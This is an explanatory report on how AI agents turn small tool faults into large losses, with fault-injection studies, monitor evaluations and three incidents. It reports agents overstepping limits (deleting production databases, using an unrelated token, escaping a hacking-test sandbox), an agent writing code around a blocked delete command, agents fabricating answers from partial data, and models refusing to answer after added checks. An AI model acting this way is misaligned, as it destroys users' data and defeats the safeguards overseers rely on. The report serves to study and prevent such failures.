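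The authorisation errors and the partial data did not affect exactly the same tasks, so part of that difference may come from the tasks. The test that changed only the payload is a fairer comparison. Its rates of 35.2% and 16.0% give about 3.4% and 1.5%.

The 0.5% is an assumption. The calculation also treats faults as independent, although real ones tend to cluster. If the order database shortens every result for an hour and then works for days, far fewer tasks encounter a fault. In the extreme case, where every call in 0.5% of tasks is faulty and no other calls are, about 0.2% of answers would be false (0.5% × 38.3%). These false answers would all occur around the same time, and comparing answers from the same hour would not expose them.

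The calculation also assumes that a faulty call does as much damage in a 20-call task as in the experiment, where the researchers broke a call they expected the task to need. In a longer task, many calls contribute little to the answer. But a second faulty call could add to the damage, and the 38.3% includes runs in which the fault changed nothing.

### Results on stronger models

Neither the agents that produced the 38.3% nor the models in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3) were the strongest available in late 2026. More capable models do better on most tasks, so it would be reasonable to expect them to make fewer of these mistakes.

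Dip and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models on their catalogue with and without faults. The model that was most accurate without faults, Sol, was wrong most often with them. Sol's accuracy was 98.6% when the catalogue worked, but it gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs, compared with 62.3% for Terra and 59.0% for Luna. A model that reliably finishes the task will also finish it with faulty data, and report a wrong number, if nothing in the result looks wrong.

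Sol responded better to evidence. A warning that the result had failed a check cut its wrong answers to 11.3%, while Terra was still wrong 53.9% of the time and Luna 63.2%. Telling the models to run the check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5% on average. But it also cut correct answers when the catalogue was working, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to give a number.

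These faults also occur outside test catalogues. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research services, and 11 ignored part of a request or cut the results short without reporting an error. One count was 691 times too large. When the researchers gave the GPT-5.6 models slightly wrong documentation for some of these services, the models reported a wrong count 57.8% of the time.

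Models also accept bad tool results on questions they could have answered alone. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), several models that scored 85% to 94% without tools adopted a corrupted result on 49% to 60% of the questions they had answered correctly by themselves. Larger models generally did so less often, but not with every tool.

In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), data-analysis agents built on GPT models completed 92% to 99% of tasks with sound data, but their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when tools returned corrupted results. Misleading results can reduce accuracy more than having no results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that one agent scored 44.8 on a 100-point measure of answer accuracy with a working search tool, 22.3 with no search results, and 4.7 when the tool returned misleading results.

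The newest models can respond to explicit errors by giving up too soon. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models that could act only through a set of tools. When a login expired and the error message gave only the cause, GPT-6 Astra logged in again and finished 75% of tasks. When the message also suggested a terminal command, which the model couldn't run, it finished 6%, although the login tool was still available. The older GPT-5.5 fell only from 76% to 58%.

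Small changes in a message's wording affected all five models' completion rates. After a message that ended with "Wait before retrying," they completed 6% of tasks on average, though repeating the call immediately would have worked. When the message named the call to repeat, they completed 88%. In most of its failures after the terminal-command message, GPT-6 Astra told the user to reconnect or sign in, or pointed to the command. The user then has to do unnecessary work but knows the task isn't finished.

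## How an agent turns a small fault into a large loss

An agent that keeps acting on a mistaken idea, especially one that can delete things, can do much more damage than an agent that gives up too soon and wastes some of its user's time. In February 2026 a coding agent destroyed an online school's database while clearing up a harmless mistake. In April another deleted a software company's database while trying to get past a login problem. In October an agent that was supposed to be taking a test copied a real company's customer records.

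### DataTalks.Club: a state file on the wrong computer

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description.

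Terraform keeps a state file that records which real resource belongs to each item in the description. Suppose the description specifies one database, and AWS creates it and names it db-417. Terraform writes that name in the state file, and on the next run it finds db-417 and leaves it alone. If the file is missing, Terraform has no record of a database and creates another, say db-903. The command "terraform destroy" deletes whatever the state file lists, so what it deletes depends on which state file is in the folder.

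| State file in the folder | Effect of "terraform apply" | Effect of "terraform destroy" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Creates a duplicate, db-903 | Deletes nothing |
| Lists db-903 | Changes nothing | Deletes the duplicate |
| Lists db-417 | Changes nothing | Deletes the original |

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS, he writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* in his newsletter, alexeyondata. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also recently changed computers. He thought the state file was in shared online storage, but it was still on the old machine.

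Claude ran Terraform, which listed about a hundred resources to create. Grigorev recalls in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had expected five or six. He had set Claude Code to skip its permission checks, so it was already creating the resources when he noticed. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. Claude correctly explained that Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure. At this point the only damage was a few duplicate resources.

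Grigorev told Claude to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he says he also warned it not to touch production and asked to see a list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed Claude to it so it could compare the new resources with the originals. He didn't notice when Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, replacing the current state file with the older one, which described production.

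Claude could not delete some of the duplicates one by one, so it turned to "terraform destroy", reasoning that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more simply. In the newsletter, Claude announces the command. In the interview, it suggests the command and Grigorev agrees. In both accounts, he saw the command and let it run. It deleted the course platform's database, private network, servers and load balancers. Shortly before, the command would probably have been correct, since the state file would have listed only duplicates.

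Claude had enough information to avoid this, since it had unpacked the archive itself and could have used Terraform to list what the command would delete. Grigorev doesn't describe any such check. He says he would never have put the production state in that folder and then run "destroy" by hand, so by the standard of a competent operator this was a model error. The misplaced state file was an ordinary configuration fault, and without it there would have been no duplicates to clean up. The loss therefore came from the configuration fault and the model error together, with a human approval along the way.

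Several controls could have prevented the loss. The simplest was a separate Terraform project, which Claude had recommended. An empty state file would have been correct there, and Claude would have had no reason to handle the production one. AWS also offers deletion protection, which blocks the deletion of a database until somebody turns the protection off. Grigorev enabled it afterwards. He would also have prevented the loss if he had read the list of what would be deleted before approving the deletion.

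Grigorev was not worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at two o'clock. But the deletion request had also removed the automatic backups, which he had not known it would do. Around midnight he upgraded his support contract, adding about 10% to his AWS costs, and support replied in about 40 minutes. The engineers found a snapshot that did not appear in his account and took about a day to make it available. While he waited, he planned how to rebuild the records of the course then running. He expected the loss of the older courses' records to be permanent. The restored table of course answers contained 1,943,200 rows.

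### PocketOS: a token for managing domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account of the deletion of the company's production data on 25 April 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion had happened the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page both date it to 24 April, while Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that it happened on the 25th.

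Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the product for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the job.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API deleted the volume that held the production database without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

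Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked whether the two environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. Crane and much of the press treated this as a confession. Live Science cautions that models produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The agent's account of what it did still has some value as evidence, since it could reread its own commands and anyone with the log could check the account. Its explanation of why it acted is much weaker evidence, because it wrote that afterward at the request of an angry user.

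The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive git commands. Git is a tool for keeping versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover disks at a hosting company, though a sensible engineer would have understood its purpose. The rule was only text in the agent's context, and the software did not enforce it.

Abdelwahab wrote Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API route that the agent used deleted the volume at once. Railway had already designed the delay, so its absence from one route was an ordinary bug rather than a precaution nobody had thought of. That bug and the agent's guess together make the deletion a compound failure. With the delay in place, Crane could have undone the request the same afternoon.

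The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may have a point, because those limits control where a token works, not what it can do there. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the sign-in system for outside apps has finer permissions. A token limited to PocketOS's production project might still have been able to delete the production disk.

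Accounts of what PocketOS recovered also conflict. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane first restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still being billed but no longer had an account in the restored database.

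PocketOS appears to have recovered all its data, although *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the three-month-old copy as the final recovery. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane announced in a post that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the post and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data back.

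PocketOS seems to have lost little or no data permanently, though only the two companies would know. Its customers lost a working weekend, partly because of a human mix-up. Railway told Chandler that a support engineer had thought somebody was already working on the request. Leib reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Crane reached Railway's chief executive.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and also delays deleting backups. Leib had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company about its part in the incident.

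### WorkOS: a test that reached a real company

WorkOS sells software that companies use to sign in and manage their users. Its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported unauthorised access to an internal sales tool. The company had found signs of an AI-assisted hacking framework, and the bulletin included a section on the rise of attacks by agents.

Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gave a different explanation. A security researcher had been running benchmarks that measure how well an agent can carry out cyberattacks. The agent being tested escaped its isolated test environment and reached WorkOS, which the researcher had not intended. The researcher learned of the incident, possibly from the first bulletin, then contacted the company and accepted responsibility.

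The agent first got into the tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. The tool combined data from WorkOS's sales and support systems, so the records included names, phone numbers, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and customers' Slack conversations. A few of the support messages contained email addresses of the customers' own users.

WorkOS lists four gaps in its protections. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool's API, which should have been private. The API accepted a weak, predictable credential meant only for use on developers' own machines. It did not limit how fast a caller could request records. WorkOS's monitoring missed the activity for five days, until an employee noticed heavy use of a connected system. By then the bulk retrieval had ended. The company had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with better protection, but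 not this one.

Closing either of the first two gaps would have stopped the agent from getting in by this route. A rate limit or an earlier alert would have reduced the number of records it took. The isolation on the researcher's side also failed, and WorkOS does not explain how.

It is much harder to tell what the agent inferred, because WorkOS doesn't name the model or describe its instructions. The agent may have taken the sales tool for part of the test, and guessing passwords is normal in a hacking benchmark. If its context included real customers' names, it should have stopped to check whether the system was in scope, as a human tester would. If it had no sign that it had left the test, the harm came from the failed isolation and WorkOS's four gaps, with no clear model error. On the public evidence, this may not have been a compound failure.

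An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs, so the identification is well supported. The assurance that no copy of the data remains is weaker because it comes from the researcher.

### Obstacles, workarounds and borrowed authority

The three incidents have a similar structure, although we don't know what started the third.

| Stage | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | WorkOS |
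|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Some duplicates would not delete individually | A credential in staging did not match | Unknown |
| Workaround | Destroy everything in the state file | Delete a disk | Unknown, but it led outside the test environment |
| Authority available | The owner's access to AWS, with permission checks off | A token for managing domain names | A predictable developer credential |
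| Action that was hard to reverse | Deleting the database and its backups | Deleting the production disk | Copying customer records |

The obstacles were minor. If Claude had stopped when it couldn't delete a duplicate, Grigorev would have had some cleaning up to do. If Cursor's agent had reported the credential mismatch, someone at PocketOS would have had to correct a setting.

People usually want an agent to look for a workaround when its first approach fails, and DeepSeek did much better in the fault-injection tests when it could change file permissions. Whether a workaround is acceptable depends on facts about the company that the agent may not know and that the tool it calls may not supply.

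Each agent used access that had been granted for another purpose. PocketOS wanted a program to manage web addresses, WorkOS's developers wanted an easy login on their own machines, and Grigorev gave Claude wide powers so it could set up a website. In each case the receiving system checked whether the credential permitted the action, but had no way to check whether the action was related to the job.

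Grigorev doubts that blocking particular commands helps much. In the Rootly interview, he repeats a story he saw on Twitter about a user who had blocked a standard command for deleting files. Codex tried the command, was refused, and wrote a short Python program that deleted the files. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates how an agent can treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. Blocking one command therefore protects the files only if the agent has no other way to delete them.

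### Why damage grows during a repair

At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agent did the serious damage while repairing something small. Abdelwahab argues that this is typical. He says a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. He offers no figures, people under pressure also make things worse, and his company had an obvious interest in drawing attention to the agent's behaviour. But the DataTalks.Club case fits his description, because Claude went from unwanted duplicates to a destroyed platform in about an hour.

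Repairs are risky partly because the system is in an unusual condition. Grigorev's AWS account contained both original resources and duplicates created from the same description, and two very different state files passed through the same folder. An agent that relies on names, or on what it read ten minutes earlier, can easily act on the wrong resource or use the wrong file.

An approval can also go out of date. Grigorev had a good reason to let Claude destroy the duplicates, and the instruction he approved still sounded right after the archive had changed what it would do. Asking him again might not have helped unless the request had included the name of the production database.

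An agent's speed makes it harder for a person to step in. PocketOS had nine seconds to do so. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another accident, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who took five seconds to react would have lost more than 2,000 files.

Grigorev and Crane both recovered their data from copies they did not know existed. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, reportedly mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. In that case, backups saved only part of the data, according to a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

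### The dispute over blame

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and said he had contacted lawyers. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, referred to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, though Railway also changed its own software. Grigorev blamed himself. People can reasonably disagree about blame, because who caused a loss, who could most easily have prevented it and who should pay for it are different questions.

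The PocketOS incident provides the strongest case for blaming the model. The agent looked for a token that nobody had given it, chose to delete a disk in response to a login problem, and did not check what the disk contained. Any one of these would be a serious mistake for an engineer. Crane had also followed the usual advice by paying for Opus 4.6, which Chandler says was Anthropic's flagship until mid-April, and by writing safety rules into the project.

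David Gerard, who writes Pivot to AI, a newsletter critical of AI, went further, telling Chandler that developers will never eliminate such errors because language models predict the next token and can't reliably tell true from false. He also said that "guardrails" mainly reassure customers. Even if he is right, the model isn't solely to blame, because whoever connects it to a production database should expect such errors and has to plan for them.

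The case against Cursor depends on what it promised. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. Cursor's software runs the agent's commands, so it could have held this one for approval. Crane also says that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that was supposed to prevent the agent from making changes. But he doesn't say which approval settings PocketOS was using in April, so we can't tell whether Cursor's protection failed or was switched off.

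Crane argues that Railway had made a catastrophic action too easy. A faulty script or a tired employee could have sent the same request with the same result. Abdelwahab defends the old design by saying that customers' deployment scripts depend on the API carrying out authenticated requests. That is a fair reason not to require a typed confirmation, but a poor one for leaving out a delay that Railway already had on its website and added to the API within days. The delay seems the most valuable of the possible repairs because it protects every Railway customer, whatever model or settings they use.

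AWS drew milder criticism. Grigorev could not understand why deleting a database should also delete its backups. But AWS offered deletion protection, which he hadn't turned on, and kept the hidden copy that saved his data.

Grigorev wrote in his alexeyondata newsletter, "This incident was my fault." He had rejected good advice, delegated commands he should have run himself, and relied on backups he had never fully tested. He told Rootly that he did not blame Claude, since he had seen the command and let it run. That may be too generous, because Claude had been told to delete only the new resources, and Claude had put the production state file in the folder. But Grigorev had set up every permission involved, so he was the person best placed to prevent the loss. He no longer lets agents run his Terraform commands.

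Crane is harder to blame as an operator. He kept a powerful token where an agent could read it, and his only recent backups were with the company that hosted the database. He says that Railway's process gave no warning of what the token could do, and Railway largely accepts this. But he could have kept an independent backup without knowing anything about tokens. He told Leib, "I thought we were protected," and said that existing tools assume a human is involved.

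Most of the responsibility for the WorkOS incident belongs to the researcher and the company. Anyone who runs an agent built to break into computers has a duty to contain it, and the researcher accepted responsibility for the failure. WorkOS acknowledged that the missing controls would have prevented or reduced the exposure. A real attacker could have found the same open tool and guessed the same credential, and would have had no reason to tell WorkOS.

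## Testing for compound failures and limiting their damage

People notice a deleted database within hours, but they may never notice a wrong revenue total, because the service responded, no software logged an error and the answer reads well.

Ordinary monitoring counts crashes, error codes and slow responses, but an agent working from bad data may produce none of these. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database query that runs without error but groups the records by the wrong field. In another, the agent reports that it left out trial accounts, although its query included them.

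In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) describe a fault of this kind in their own agent, which diagnoses problems from records of a Linux system's activity. The harness cut long tool results off at a fixed length. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, leaving broken data each time. Within the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%, because the second came later in the text. The largest prompt used only 5.75% of the available space, so prompt size gave no reason to suspect that the model was missing anything.

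The agent found the culprit in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired harness, and in all 15 after the researchers put the fault back. But with the fault, the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, and to 76 when the researchers also reversed the order of the data. A team that charted tool calls per task might therefore spot such a fault even while its success rate looked fine.

Developers can also use logs to detect changes in how an agent works. During Claude Code's decline in 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing it first. Measuring such a shift doesn't require knowing the right answer to each task, though a change in the users' tasks could also cause it.

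### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal assistant that Wu built on OpenClaw and runs on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, write digests and send them to Wu's chat apps. The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which something failed in the live system while every automatic indicator looked healthy. Wu later wrote a full investigation of each incident.

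| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from the one used for development | 1 | A monitoring script stopped for seven days because macOS handled some text differently |
| The code assumes a setup that doesn't exist | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software hides an error or strips out its cause | 5 | An alert said only "HTTP 502" when a provider's free quota had run out |
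| The system turns an error into false content | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Somebody misses a step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | A new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu found that the simplest coding errors surfaced quickly, while the faults that lasted longest were in the connections between parts that each worked correctly.

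The false crisis report is the error-page case that Panthi and Abdelfattah cite. It began when one malformed character cut a request short and produced an error. A logging function then wrote the error message to the same output stream as the data, and the next program saved it among the day's notes. A model asked to find themes in those notes wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Wu kept log messages out of the notes by adding one operator that sends them to a separate stream.

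That was a compound failure. So was an incident in which the software saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When Wu asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to give a system program full access to the disk. But another incident in the same class involved no model error. A model call failed, and a conventional program filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it.

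The system's 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and 827 further checks passed during most of the incidents. Wu noticed about 70% of the failures by reading the output, and now spends 30 minutes a week using the product as an ordinary user would, without writing any code. The tests' poor record partly reflects how Wu chose the cases, because a bug that a test caught in time never became a silent incident.

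An audit of the first 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand would have prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from happening again. Sixty-seven checks had never worked because they ran an empty piece of code. They passed for months before Wu discovered the fault by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that its check still passed.

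These numbers come from one system with one owner, who may be unusually attentive, as Wu acknowledges. Claude helped write the investigations and drafted the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. The study also excludes failures nobody had found yet, so the true delays may be longer.

### Recording a run and changing one response

A developer can look for such failures before release by breaking the tools on purpose. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present a free tool that does this in three steps:

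1. It runs the agent with its real tools and records every response.
2. It runs the agent again from the recording but alters one response, for example by replacing a current figure with an old one.
3. The developer adds a fix, and the tool repeats the run with the same alteration.

Because the task and the other recorded responses stay the same, the developer can see whether the fix worked. If the altered response leads the agent to make an unrecorded call, that call goes to the live tool. The first run also performs real actions, so testing on a copy of the system is safer.

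Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios. The best, built on DeepSeek, passed 105, and the weakest, built on Llama, passed 77. The two scored almost the same on the 40 scenarios that simulate attacks, but on the 80 that simulate accidental faults, the DeepSeek agent passed 68 and the Llama agent 39. All five agents did worst when a tool returned bad data without an error. When asked for India's current population, three of them gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, although the tool's response included the year.

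The researchers then tried several fixes on the Llama agent. The table shows how many of the ten scenarios for each fault it passed.

| Fault | No fix | Automatic retry | All fixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Contradictory data | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 |
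| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retrying worked so well because the repeated call received the real response. Many real timeouts also clear on a retry, but real permission refusals usually don't, so the perfect score on denied permission means little. Retrying can't help with stale data, because stale data produces no error to trigger a retry.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the same agent with no fix passed eight of the ten server-error scenarios in the main comparison and five in this one.

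AgentCheck alters one response per run, so it can show whether a single bug causes a model to make an error. But it would not have reproduced the DataTalks.Club accident, in which a missing state file led to duplicates and an old state file then replaced the current one. A successful fix also applies only to the fault and scenario that the developer tested.

### What a fault-injection test can prove

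Suppose a tool reports that it has changed a customer's flight, but the reservation is still the same. The agent tells the customer that the change went through. A test would count this as a failure whether the agent ignored evidence that the reservation hadn't changed or never saw any.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that many fault-injection tests don't separate these cases. They ran the flight scenario 141 times with five models and recorded when each agent first saw the unchanged reservation.

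| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Overall, the agents relied on the false report in 101 runs, or 72%. Among the runs in which they had seen the evidence in time, they relied on the report in 30%. The 72% figure is the right one for a business that wants to know how often this bug would mislead customers. It doesn't measure how often the models disregard evidence, because it includes runs in which they hadn't seen the evidence in time.

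The distinction also matters for the counterfactual test. An agent that has read the unchanged reservation and still announces the new flight has made a model error. If it never looked, the classification depends on whether a careful travel agent would have double-checked a success message, and many would not.

Models differ in how often they check. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it in 30. The interface also affects how often agents check. In a separate comparison, when He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, rereading fell from 61 of 115 runs to 18, and reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115. A company could add such a cue to its own tools with very little work.

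### A monitor that used the same rows

Another approach is to check the agent's work while it runs. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, tested a monitor that combined ordinary code with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error had appeared, the model reviewed each step and could tell the agent to change course. Before the agent submitted its answer, the monitor ran up to four checks:

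1. Code looked for the answer's main figures in the tool results and objected if none of them appeared there.
2. If the answer contained nothing that code could check, the monitor asked the agent to restate it.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeated the calculation from the rows the agent had retrieved.
4. In the remaining cases, the model judged whether the agent had answered a different question from the one asked.

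The researchers relied on code because an earlier version, in which the model judged whether an answer was invented, had rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. In the final version, the agent could revise its answer once after an objection.

The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulted runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. With the monitor, Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

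With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. For example, the code would accept the $32,000 figure from the agent that received half of a revenue table, because the rows it received do add up to $32,000. The step-by-step review didn't help either, because it started only after an error, and a shortened table doesn't cause one. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

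### When several checks fail together

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards meant to be independent. The agent, the search for its figures and the repeated calculation all depended on the same incomplete rows.

Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses 10% of faults. If they fail independently, all three miss the same fault 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once. Reliability engineers write the miss rate of one check as *p* and the shared fraction as β (beta). The chance that all three miss is then

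β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³ = 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%.

The first term is the chance that all three checks miss an error for a shared reason, and the second is the chance that they all miss it for separate reasons. The first term accounts for nearly all of the total, so another check of the same kind would barely reduce it.

| Checks, each missing 10% of faults | Faults that get past all of them, per 10,000 |
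|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 10 |
| Three, a fifth of misses shared | 205 |
| Four, a fifth of misses shared | 200 |
| Three, a twentieth of misses shared | 59 |

A β of a fifth may be too low when all the checks are language models. In Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, two model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, a β of nearly a half. A judge and a set of fixed rules, however, failed almost independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. Using better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, were especially likely to make the same mistakes.

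A useful extra check therefore needs its own source of information. For the revenue table, code could query the database for the row count and compare it with the number of rows the agent received. This check still wouldn't detect that the database was out of date.

### Making missing data visible

A tool that can return partial data should report how much it has returned, for example "500 of 1,000 rows", so that the harness can fetch the rest or stop the agent from presenting a total. If the harness can do neither, an explicit error is safer than partial data. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, replacing partial data with a denial cut fabrication by more than half.

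Many tools don't disclose such limits. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) used an agent to test 15 scientific databases and similar resources. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, most commonly missing data. One database capped its results, and the agent presented them as complete. The researchers chose cases where they already suspected a fault, so 91 in 198 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. They suggest that tools state their limits in a form that software can read.

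The harness must also avoid creating partial data itself. Sehgal and colleagues changed theirs to cut long results between records instead of in the middle of one. None of the 864 recorded results they replayed broke under the new rule. On a recording from a large working system, the agent then found the faulty service in three of six runs, compared with none of five under the old rule. This is encouraging, but there were few runs, and half still failed with the new rule. Two of the seven popular agent toolkits they examined cut results by position in the text, as their own harness had before the change.

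Counting rows needs an extra query, which can be slow on a large table, and some services can't provide the total. An agent that refuses to work with partial data will also leave some questions unanswered when a rough answer would have been enough.

Simply labelling a doubtful result is easier but less effective. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found that marking search results as low in reliability made every model tested less likely to repeat false information, but didn't entirely prevent it. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning and wrote down the correct value, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. It is therefore safer for the harness to enforce a completeness rule than to rely on the model to follow it.

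### Limiting what an agent can destroy

Other safeguards limit the damage from errors that get through. Giving each job a token with only the permissions it needs would have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting a disk with a token meant for web addresses. The evidence for narrow tokens comes from incidents like that one, not experiments, but the reasoning is simple, because a token's limits apply whatever the model does. However, somebody has to set up and renew more tokens, and jobs will sometimes stop because a permission is missing. The service also has to offer permissions for individual actions, which Railway mostly did not.

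Backups should be in an account that the agent's credentials can't reach. Grigorev and Crane both recovered their data from copies outside the agent's control, though only by luck. The extra storage usually costs little compared with what the data is worth, but somebody also has to practise restoring the backups. In Wu's longest silent failure, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. macOS was blocking both the backup program and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal.

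The software that carries out a dangerous action should require the confirmation, because a rule in the agent's instructions can disappear or the agent can ignore it. Wu's agent once wrote "task complete" in a file it treated as notes. Whenever that file contained text, the software instructed the model to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention, and then removed the code from outgoing messages. As a result, every message from the user got a blank reply for 13 hours. Wu then changed the software between the agent and its files to block any write to that file.

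Confirmations interrupt people, who stop reading them after seeing many. A delay before permanent deletion, like the one Railway added, requires nobody's attention at the time. Companies can also block dangerous commands with fixed rules, but these need regular updates. The rules Yang tested missed 13.4% of dangerous actions overall and 52.9% in a set of cases from areas the rules were not written for.

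### Testing the version that customers use

Anthropic's staff missed the Claude Code faults of 2026 partly because many of them used different versions from the public. The company has since promised that more employees will use the exact public version, and that it will test every change to the instructions more broadly on each model. Wu had a similar problem on a smaller scale when a repair that worked on the development machine failed twice in one day on the production machine. Using the public version leaves staff less time to try out unreleased features, and broader testing adds work to each release.

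Anthropic also promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches everyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect, but the fault may still go unnoticed. For example, if a change lowers an agent's task completion rate from 70% to 67%, a company needs about 3,800 tasks with the change and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A small firm might need weeks to collect that many.

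Dividing the results by server, model and software version helps detect faults that affect few requests. In the earlier example, a bad server handled 0.8% of requests and completed 50% of its tasks. Detecting its effect on the overall success rate would take about 1.3 million tasks in each group being compared. Comparing the bad server with a good one would take about 90 tasks on each, which the bad server would reach after roughly 11,000 requests to the whole service. This requires the company to record which server handled each request and have some way to tell whether a task succeeded.

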